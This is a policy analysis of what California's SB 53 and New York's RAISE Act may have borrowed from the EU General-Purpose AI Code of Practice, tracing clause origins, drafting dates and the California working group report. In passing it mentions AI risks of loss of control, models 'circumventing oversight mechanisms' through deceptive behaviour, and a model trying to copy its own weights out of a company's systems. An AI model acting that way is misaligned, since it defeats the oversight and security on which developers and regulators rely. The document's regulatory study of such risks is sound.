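# What California's and New York's frontier AI laws borrowed from the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

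## The laws, the Code and the order in which they were written

In 2025 the European Union, California and New York each wrote rules for the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The EU issued a voluntary code of practice to accompany its binding AI Act, while the states passed statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three call for developers to describe in writing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The Code and SB 53 also call for a report on each new model.

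The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than a year before either state had a comparable statute. But the Code, the European text with the closest American counterparts, became final only on 10 July 2025. By then New York's legislature had passed its bill, and California's SB 53 already contained versions of all three devices. California's legislature had also passed an earlier bill on the same subject in 2024, which the governor vetoed. Borrowing could therefore in principle have run in either direction, so any claim of borrowing has to be tested clause by clause.

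### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

One part of the AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile systems behind chatbots, agents and many other products. Article 53 requires them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. These providers must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

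Providers can use the Code to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter covers those in Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. Only this chapter has American counterparts. Its signatories write a Safety and Security Framework, submit a Safety and Security Model Report before they release a model, and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They send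 the framework and the report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider within their scope. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with those duties, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Firms that don't sign must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they do this with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

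The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

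Most of the leading American developers signed the Code. Euronews put the number of initial signatories at 26 companies on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but it is unclear whether withdrawals explain the shorter list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign on 18 July 2025 and was still absent from the list in September 2026. Its Chief Global Affairs Officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

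### The two state laws

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies and names Meta among them. If that is right, the law applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the EU Code.

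Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

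New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two versions. The legislature passed the original on 12 June 2025. It required large developers to keep a safety and security protocol and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General would enforce it, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 subject to a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs on condition that the legislature then changes the law as agreed. She signed the amended version, which is much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026.

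### American predecessors and the thresholds

Lawmakers in both states had older American texts to work from. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded, required developers to report to the federal government on models whose training exceeded 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is a rough measure of a model's scale. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, used the same figure in 2024 and added a second condition, a training cost above $100 million.

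SB 1047 went much further than anything now in force in California. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, the bill would have required a developer to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties ranging from 10 per cent of the model's computing cost for a first offence to 30 per cent for repeated ones. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the scheme. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, but he accepted the need for safety protocols. He then convened the working group whose California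 Report on Frontier AI Policy became the stated basis of SB 53.

The original RAISE Act and the July text of SB 53 both reuse the vetoed bill's phrase "safety and security protocol", so European influence isn't needed to explain why they contain it.

The history of the thresholds is more mixed. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, so a model between the two can carry the EU's heaviest duties but fall outside SB 53. California plainly took its number from within the United States. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". It was referring to their flexibility, since all three allow for changes in scope as the technology develops. The July text accordingly let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation,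 taking into account thresholds in international standards. The final law dropped that power and gives the Department of Technology the weaker task of recommending updates to the legislature each year. The department must still consider international standards, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

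The revenue test has yet another origin. The AI Act's alternative criteria for systemic risk include a model's size, capabilities and number of users, but not its developer's revenue. SB 53 had no revenue test on 8 July. The committee proposed one of $100 million at its July hearing and traced the figure to a transparency framework that Anthropic had published on 7 July. By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

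### What each text could have drawn on

SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, but for its first six months it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments on 8 July added the provisions that resemble the Code. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced them on 9 July as a way to write the working group's recommendations into law. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July.

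| Date | Text | European material public at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft of the Code | AI Act; two earlier drafts |
| 12 June 2025 | Original RAISE Act passes the legislature | AI Act; three drafts of the Code |
| 17 June 2025 | California report | AI Act; three drafts |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as amended, with framework, model report and incident reporting | AI Act; three drafts |
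| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | |
| 17 July 2025 | SB 53 as amended after the committee hearing | AI Act; final Code, one week old |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 as amended, in substance the final text | AI Act; final Code |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | AI Act; final Code |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | AI Act; final Code |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act | AI Act; final Code |

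The original RAISE Act and the July text of SB 53 could therefore draw on the AI Act and on drafts of the Code, but not on the final Code. However, the third draft already contained 16 commitments on safety and security, including model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. International observers also sat in on the drafting, so an interested American lawmaker could have known a good deal about the Code before July. The dates rule out only explanations that depend on wording new to the final version.

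The final Code could therefore have influenced SB 53 only through the changes made after 10 July. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records three rounds of them, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The committee's reasons for the first round drew mostly on American sources. It supported the disclosure of capability thresholds with passages from Google's and OpenAI's model documents, which it had found in the California report, and explained the faster notice for emergencies by comparison with New York's 72 hours. The September changes mostly cut the bill back. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One September change did bring California closer to European practice, by letting developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from the internal use of models instead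 of publishing the assessments. The committee presented this, too, as a concession to the bill's opponents.

### Four relations between a European and an American clause

The dates of two texts can rule out one as a source for the other, but they are not enough to prove borrowing. A clause that appears in both the EU Code and a state law may have got there in at least four ways, each of which requires different evidence.

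Copied wording is the easiest kind of borrowing to prove. The proof requires finding a run of distinctive words, or an odd detail such as an unusual number or an idiosyncratic list, in both the earlier and the later text. It also requires searching for a third text that both drafters could have copied. Stock phrases such as "serious incident" are very weak evidence.

An adopted concept leaves no such trace, because the later drafters put the idea into their own words. The best evidence of adoption is an acknowledgement, together with the lack of an earlier domestic source. The committee's remark about inspiration is such an acknowledgement, but it credits the AI Act, not the Code, and concerns how the bill sets its scope. Knowledge of the European rules is not enough to show borrowing. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, contrasts California's public disclosure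 with the EU's private disclosure to a government agency, which shows that Wiener's staff knew the European scheme and presented their own as a departure from it.

Drafters deliberately harmonise one law with another when they align the two so that one set of documents or one report will satisfy both. A law written this way would normally include a clause that recognises compliance with the other law, or at least state that purpose. SB 53 has a recognition clause for incident reports, but it only allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead. If a law has no clause or statement linking it to the other, a similar deadline or list of contents is compatible with harmonisation but falls well short of proving it.

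The last possibility is that the laws and the Code both drew on an earlier text or practice. Showing this requires a document older than both and a plausible route from it into each. Developers' own safety policies are the obvious candidate, and Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. This possibility needs checking before the others because a shared source can look like borrowing. In September, two months after the final Code was published, SB 53 replaced the word "protocol" with "framework", the Code's word. But OpenAI had called its own policy a "Preparedness Framework" since 2023, and the drafters of both the Code and the bill could have read it.

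## What the California working group report took from Europe

Senator Wiener and the sponsors of SB 53 gave the most credit to the report of the working group that Governor Newsom convened after his 2024 veto. If European ideas reached the bill indirectly, they most probably came through this report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out principles on transparency, third-party assessment, the reporting of harmful events and the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers. The final version appeared on 17 June, three weeks before SB 53 gained its main provisions.

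The report never mentions the Code in its main text, its summary of public feedback or its 145 references. Bommasani and colleagues cite only one code of conduct for AI developers, the G7's, for its concern with securing model weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns in training). They must have known about the EU's Code, because three drafts were public by March 2025 and Bommasani was helping to write it. They may have left it out because it was unfinished, but they did cite bills that were still pending in New York and Illinois. The report does mention the AI Act, in the introduction and in the chapters on transparency and thresholds.

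### Transparency and outside assessment

The case for transparency begins with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani co-wrote. The index scores 14 major developers on what they disclose to the public. They averaged 34 per cent on training data, 31 per cent on measures against risk and 15 per cent on the effects of their models once in use.

Bommasani and colleagues then reviewed the existing rules. They listed the AI Act alongside AB 2013 (a California statute on training data), the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration and the G7 had secured, and the commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They concluded that all of these left crucial elements of transparency unaddressed, and they didn't single out the AI Act as the precedent to follow.

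The working group differed from the EU mainly on who should receive developers' disclosures. Except on training data and copyright, the AI Act directs these disclosures, including those on how developers reduce risk, to public authorities and to firms that build on the models. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should often favour publication, since journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources to look for it. SB 53 follows this advice, so the contrast Wiener's office later drew with the EU reflects the working group's recommendation.

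The group asked for more openness in five areas: how developers acquire data, their safety practices, their security, their testing before release and the effects of their models in use. It cited the AI Act as a precedent for only the first two, alongside AB 2013 for data acquisition and alongside the Seoul commitments and the vetoed SB 1047 for safety practices. SB 53 took up safety, security and testing but left out data acquisition, one of the two areas for which the group had cited the AI Act.

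The group also asked California to consider the overlap with rules elsewhere and to harmonise "where appropriate", so that developers active in several jurisdictions would not have to do the same work twice. Public comment may have prompted this advice. The group received more than 60 submissions on its March 2025 draft, and some raised opportunities to harmonise with the AI Act and with international standards. The group lists references to harmonisation among its revisions to the transparency chapter. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions, but the group withheld the names, so it is unclear whether developers asked for the change. A legislature could follow the advice without copying European text, for example by accepting a report that a developer had written for another regulator.

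Bommasani and colleagues cited no European model for third-party assessment. They wanted people with no commercial tie to a developer to test its models, because outsiders are more numerous, more varied and more independent than any team it employs or hires. But developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. They proposed adopting "safe harbours" from cybersecurity, which protect people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for the same protection in AI in March 2024. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted channels for passing on what outsiders find, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. They wrote favourably of auditing in general but did not work out a duty to hire an auditor.

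### Incident reporting and thresholds

The chapter on incidents takes the term "adverse event" from medicine, where it means an unexpected harm that comes to light after a product is in use. Nearly all its examples of reporting systems are American. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, two federal health agencies run a shared database of reactions after vaccination, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency receives reports of cyberattacks. The only example specific to AI is the AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles from news reports. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but Bommasani and colleagues did not mention it in this chapter.

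The California working group report based its list of benefits on a 2023 recommendation from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US federal government. Some of the same people wrote both documents, according to a footnote in the report. The proposal therefore has a documented US source, and a European one isn't needed to explain it.

The group advised lawmakers to limit reporting at first to a "tightly defined set of harms", because agencies in other fields had asked for too much and struggled to find the important reports among the rest. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily. Agencies with relevant expertise would see the reports and use their existing powers before seeking new ones. The group proposed no deadline, so SB 53's 15-day deadline must come from another source.

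The chapter on thresholds drew more on European law. Bommasani and colleagues compared the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order and recommended neither. Training compute can be estimated before training starts, but they argued that it is a poor guide to risk because it takes no account of how widely people use a model. More efficient methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and developers increasingly use compute when a model is answering instead of when it is learning. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a compute threshold might serve as an easy first filter, but that lawmakers should not rely on it alone.

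Bommasani and colleagues were interested in how the AI Act allows departures from its own numerical threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists alternative criteria for systemic risk, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a dangerous model that the numerical thresholds miss. The report cited these provisions to support its own conclusion that lawmakers should be able to replace a metric altogether as well as adjust its value. It acknowledged that it had adopted this concept from Europe, but the concept comes from the AI Act and not from the Code.

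### Experts who worked on both texts

Four of the thirteen experts who drafted the Code also worked on the California report. Rishi Bommasani, the closest link, was one of the report's two lead writers and a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright, so he worked on the Code's Transparency chapter, which has no counterpart in SB 53. The other three worked on the Safety and Security chapter and had smaller roles in California. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, a vice-chair of the Code's working group on governance, belonged to the report's writing and editing group. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's group on technical measures against risk, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another vice-chair for governance, reviewed the report's March draft.

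These names prove that people with detailed knowledge of the Code helped write and review the report, but not that anything passed from one text to the other. The report doesn't record who wrote which chapter, and the writing and editing group's work ranged from first drafts to analyzing feedback. The named reviewers commented on the report, but the writers may not have taken their advice. The overlap also doesn't show which way any idea traveled, because researchers based in California could have taken an American idea to Brussels as easily as they could have brought a European one home.

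The chapter on incidents counts against the idea that the four used the report to import the Code. It is an obvious place to look for the Code's influence, because the Code's third draft already provided for incident reporting and all four were in a position to know that. Yet this is the chapter that ignores European law, though experts can pass on a concept without citing it.

Earlier work by the same people is a more concrete candidate for a common source. Bommasani is the first author of seven works in the report's reference list, including the transparency index and a 2023 paper on dividing models into tiers. Another candidate is the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio led and Bommasani helped to write. The California group drew on that report for its account of risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The same three risks appear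 in SB 53's opening findings. The safety report came out two months before the Code's third draft, early enough to inform both the Code and the California report, although the AI Act had already covered similar risks in 2024.

A third document connects the Code to the bill's sponsors. Bommasani and colleagues cited *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt, Anderljung and others, when they asked what developers should disclose and to whom. A July 2025 press release from Encode AI identified one of the paper's co-authors, Thomas Woodside, as a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53. Bengio endorsed the bill in the same release, a day before the Commission published the final Code. So a small circle of experts was active on both sides of the Atlantic and had published on disclosure before the Code or SB 53 existed. That makes a shared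 source plausible for the general approach, but establishing one for any particular clause would require comparing the wording.

### How the recommendations became amendments

The opening findings of SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed them in July 2025, repeat several sentences from the working group report almost word for word. One is a warning that companies that study the effects of their own technologies can come to know far more than the public does, which Bommasani and colleagues had written about oil companies and climate research. Another repeats the report's sixth principle, which lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The bill's version leaves out third-party evaluations, which its 8 July text did not require.

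The committee's analysis matched the bill to the report subject by subject, quoting the relevant passages, and then proposed amendments that went further. It did not mention the Code, although the hearing was six days after the Commission published the final version.

| Subject in the California report | SB 53 as amended on 8 July | Amendments proposed for the hearing on 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security practices | Developers publish a safety and security protocol | They add their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and state whether they can shut a model down |
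| Testing before release | Developers publish a transparency report, including the access and independence of any outside testers | They explain how the evidence supports their results and state whether a model has reached a threshold |
| Incident reporting | Developers report within 15 days; the public may report too | Developers give notice of imminent danger within 24 hours; the Attorney General issues a yearly anonymised summary |
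| Third-party assessment | Developers disclose how they use third parties | Developers undergo annual independent audits from 2030 |
| Adaptable thresholds | The Attorney General can redefine "large developer" | A revenue test of $100 million supplements the compute threshold |

The sponsors traced some clauses to individual sentences in the report. In their letter of support, which the committee reprinted, they say that the clause requiring developers to explain a decision to release a model rests on the report's discussion of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The July text required an explanation only when a release would pose a catastrophic risk, and the committee's amendment extended the duty to every release that requires a transparency report.

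These attributions call for some caution because Newsom had commissioned the report, which gave the senator and his allies good reason to present the new bill as the governor's own policy. Several of the bill's elements also predate the report, since SB 1047 had already contained a safety and security protocol, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. The report may have justified keeping these elements more than it inspired them.

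The bill's opponents also cited the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill relied on compute alone, when the working group had accepted compute only as a first filter. They also wanted the bill to focus on "marginal risk", the report's term for dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. In the letters the committee reprinted, neither side based its arguments on European law.

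Two of the amendments went further than the report's recommendations. The report's concrete proposals on third-party assessment would have protected outside researchers, whereas the committee wanted developers to pay auditors to check whether they were following their own protocols. The committee defended this requirement by quoting the report at length and by citing as examples SB 1047 and, as the committee read it, the RAISE Act. Some commenters on the March draft had called the auditing field immature, so the committee postponed the requirement until 2030, and the legislature later dropped it.

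The revenue test is harder to reconcile with the report. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model. The committee cited their criticism of compute thresholds and then added a threshold based on company size. Elsewhere, though, the report says that a revenue threshold can suit a law meant to spare start-ups, and the committee stated that this was its purpose.

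The Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer", which the final law omits, is the provision in the table that most clearly derives from European law. The committee quoted the report's passage on Annex XIII and the scientific panel immediately before writing that the bill drew inspiration from the AI Act, so the influence it acknowledged came at least partly through the working group. The group's own contribution is visible in the factors that the Attorney General would have had to weigh, three of which match tests that the report proposes for any threshold: how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the measurement is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

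## The published safety framework in the EU Code and in SB 53

A developer writes a safety framework to cover all of its most capable models, before it knows how the next one will perform. The framework is therefore a promise about which dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Both the Code and SB 53 require a framework, but they differ in how much of its content the developer may choose.

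### How the Code's framework works

Commitment 1 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to create a framework, put it into effect, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the practices developers already accept as best.

Most of the required content concerns the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The signatory divides each major risk into "systemic risk tiers", which it defines mainly by what a model can do. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can give a novice real help in making a known pathogen. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the current model's level. The framework sets out the safeguards the signatory would need at each tier. It also estimates when the signatory will have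 a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

The signatory must also name the points in development at which it will run quick additional tests, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute, and identify who is responsible for managing risk. It must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed with a model. It must finish approving the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market.

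A signatory puts the framework into effect by running those tests, monitoring its models after release and responding to serious incidents. Before releasing a model, it also carries out a full assessment in four steps. It identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. The decision must include a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and users may find ways round the safeguards. The signatory may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can mean withholding or recalling the model.

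The signatory reassesses the framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or staff aren't following it. The signatory must record each departure from the framework and the reason for it, and plan a remedy where more departures are likely. Each new version includes a log of what changed and why.

Signatories give the AI Office the complete, unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. They publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", after removing sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

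### The ten subjects in SB 53

Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects.

Several of the subjects follow the order in which a developer would assess a model. The developer describes how it sets and tests thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. It also describes how it reviews the results and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively within the company, and how it uses third parties to check them. The remaining subjects are how the developer secures unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, governs itself internally, manages the risks of using models internally, incorporates outside standards, and updates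 the framework.

SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain each redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. Californians can therefore read the framework apart from the redactions, whereas in the EU only the AI Office is sure to receive more than a summary.

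### Where the elements came from

The idea of a framework appeared in the Code's drafts before it appeared in SB 53. In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) committed signatories to a "Safety and Security Framework" that would keep risks "within acceptable levels". But California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the Commission appointed the Code's drafters, so nothing that SB 53 inherited from SB 1047 can have come from the Code.

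The table gives the date by which each element was in each text. Elements dated July 2025 may have appeared in an earlier draft of the Code.

| Element, with its item number in § 22757.12(a) | Counterpart in the Code | In the Code by | In SB 53 by | Likeliest relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside standards (1) | Fourth recital | March 2025 | September 2025 | No link shown; SB 53 used similar words elsewhere on 8 July |
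| Capability thresholds (2) | Measures 1.1 and 4.1 | March 2025 | 16 July 2025, as a committee amendment | Common ancestor: developers' own policies |
| Mitigations (3) | Measures 1.1 and 5.1 | March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Common ancestor: developers' own policies |
| Review before deployment (4) | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 | March 2025 | September 2025 | Adopted concept possible, but SB 1047 had a similar duty |
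| Third-party assessment (5) | Appendix 3.5 | July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | American sources: SB 1047 and the California report |
| Updating (6) | Measure 1.3 | July 2025 | 8 July 2025; yearly review in September | Adopted concept possible for the yearly review only |
| Security of model weights (7) | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | American source: SB 1047 |
| Incident response (8) | Measure 8.1 and Commitment 9 | March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | No link shown |
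| Internal governance (9) | Commitment 8 | March 2025 | September 2025 | Adopted concept possible |
| Internal use (10) | Measures 1.1 and 4.2 | July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Copied wording, but from the California report |

None of the ten items reproduces distinctive wording from the Code. The closest match is in the security items, where SB 53 protects "unreleased model weights" and the Code "unreleased model parameters". Both are ordinary names for the same thing, and SB 1047 had already required cybersecurity safeguards. The table omits harmonisation because SB 53 has no clause accepting a framework written for the EU and doesn't state an aim of aligning the two documents.

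The only copied phrase comes from the California report. SB 53 requires developers to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The report had used the same three words three weeks before they appeared in the bill, in a passage on deceptive behaviour that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July. In their letter of support, the bill's sponsors wrote that the items on internal use and cybersecurity "directly mirror" the report and that others came from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. They didn't specify which others, and they credited no European text.

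The source of the thresholds is harder to trace, but developers' own policies are the best-supported candidate because they have documented links to both texts. The committee proposed thresholds six days after the Commission published the final Code, and its amendment allowed for "multiple tiered thresholds", which sounds like the Code's risk tiers. However, the committee took the idea from the Google and OpenAI documents it quoted, and it described such thresholds as ubiquitous among developers. The Code's drafters knew of the same practice, since Oliver and colleagues wrote that industry best practice and developers' experience had informed their draft.

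The strongest evidence of European influence is what the legislature added to SB 53 in September, when the final Code was already public. Four of the additions have counterparts in the Code: the item on outside standards, the review before deployment, the item on governance and the yearly review. The overlap suggests influence, but each addition is common in corporate risk management, and none shares wording with the Code. SB 1047 had also required an assessment before deployment.

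The same round of changes removed two other items with European counterparts. The July version of the bill would have required developers to explain which models they excluded from their protocols as posing no material risk, and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The Code has a comparable exemption for models no more dangerous than an earlier one, and it requires reproducible evaluations. A legislature trying to align its bill with the Code would have had good reason to keep both items.

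### From "protocol" to "framework"

The change of name in September, from "safety and security protocol" to "frontier AI framework", is the most visible step towards the Code's vocabulary.

SB 53's "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework" after July, but its definition stayed the same: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The new name borrows the word "framework" from the Code but not the Code's meaning, which is an outline of the measures that keep systemic risks acceptable.

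The drafters did not choose the European name either. The Code's full term is "Safety and Security Framework", and the July bill used "safety and security protocol". Changing "protocol" to "framework" would have matched the Code, but the drafters also replaced "safety and security" with "frontier AI", which isn't part of the Code's term.

The legislature most likely chose the new name because it was closer to the ones developers were using for their own policies. A change in the bill's opening findings suggests this. In July the findings stated that developers had voluntarily committed to creating "safety and security protocols". In the signed law they state that the major developers have established "frontier AI frameworks" as an industry best practice. Both versions credit the companies with what is evidently the same practice.

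### The clause on international standards

The version that introduced the new name also added a new first item to the list, which requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Most leading American developers had signed the Code by September, so the legislature could have had the Code in mind.

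But the clause names no document or jurisdiction, and the people who wrote the Code didn't regard it as an international standard. Oliver and colleagues wrote in March that the Code might serve as a "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard", a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter said when it was published that it could be "a starting point for global standards". Under the chapter's fourth recital, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. Both the Code and SB 53 therefore refer to standards written by other bodies, but neither refers to the other.

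The September drafters could also have taken the phrase from an earlier version of the bill. In the 8 July version, the clause on the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer" referred to "widely accepted national and international standards".

One piece of evidence favours a broader reading of "international standards", one that includes guidance from other governments and so could cover the Code. When the committee explained the Attorney General's power in July, it wrote that he would have to consider "standards and guidance from other jurisdictions, including federal and international bodies". But the committee was describing a different provision, and the clause on frameworks did not yet exist, so its explanation is weak evidence of what the legislature meant in September.

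The official summaries don't settle the question. The digest at the head of the signed bill only repeats the clause's words. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reviewed the text on 12 September, before the final vote, but its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), doesn't discuss the clause or mention the EU. The analysis reprints a letter from the bill's sponsors, but they had written it by July, when the bill still required a protocol.

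A developer may use the clause to bring in the Code, whether or not the legislature intended this. It could argue that a document signed by most of its competitors represents "industry-consensus best practices", and then explain in its Californian framework how it follows the Code. This would be voluntary, and the developer would still have to cover the other nine subjects.

### Describing and prescribing

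The Code contains a rule for deciding whether to release a model, and SB 53 doesn't. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but doesn't forbid deployment after an alarming result. A developer could set its thresholds very high, or reserve the right to release a model that exceeds them, and still comply by publishing that policy and following it. The closest SB 53 comes to a standard of conduct is a finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but no penalty is attached to that finding.

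Before the Code existed, California had considered a stricter rule in SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom's veto of that bill is a better explanation for SB 53's lack of an acceptability test than a decision to reject the European approach. The committee stressed in July that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards".

The Code also sets minimum standards for security, while SB 53 requires only that developers describe their practices. A signatory of the Code must at least plan for an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. It must also guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The Code lists specific defences, such as 256-bit encryption of stored weights and background checks on staff with access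 to them, but a signatory may use others that achieve the same objective. A developer with weak security could meet SB 53's requirement by describing that security accurately, though this might bring bad publicity.

The Code is also more specific than SB 53 about outside testing and governance. Signatories must have independent experts evaluate a model unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of these evaluations. Under the Code, a developer's governance will normally suffice if a board committee oversees risk and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. SB 53 lets developers decide how much outside testing to do and how to organize governance.

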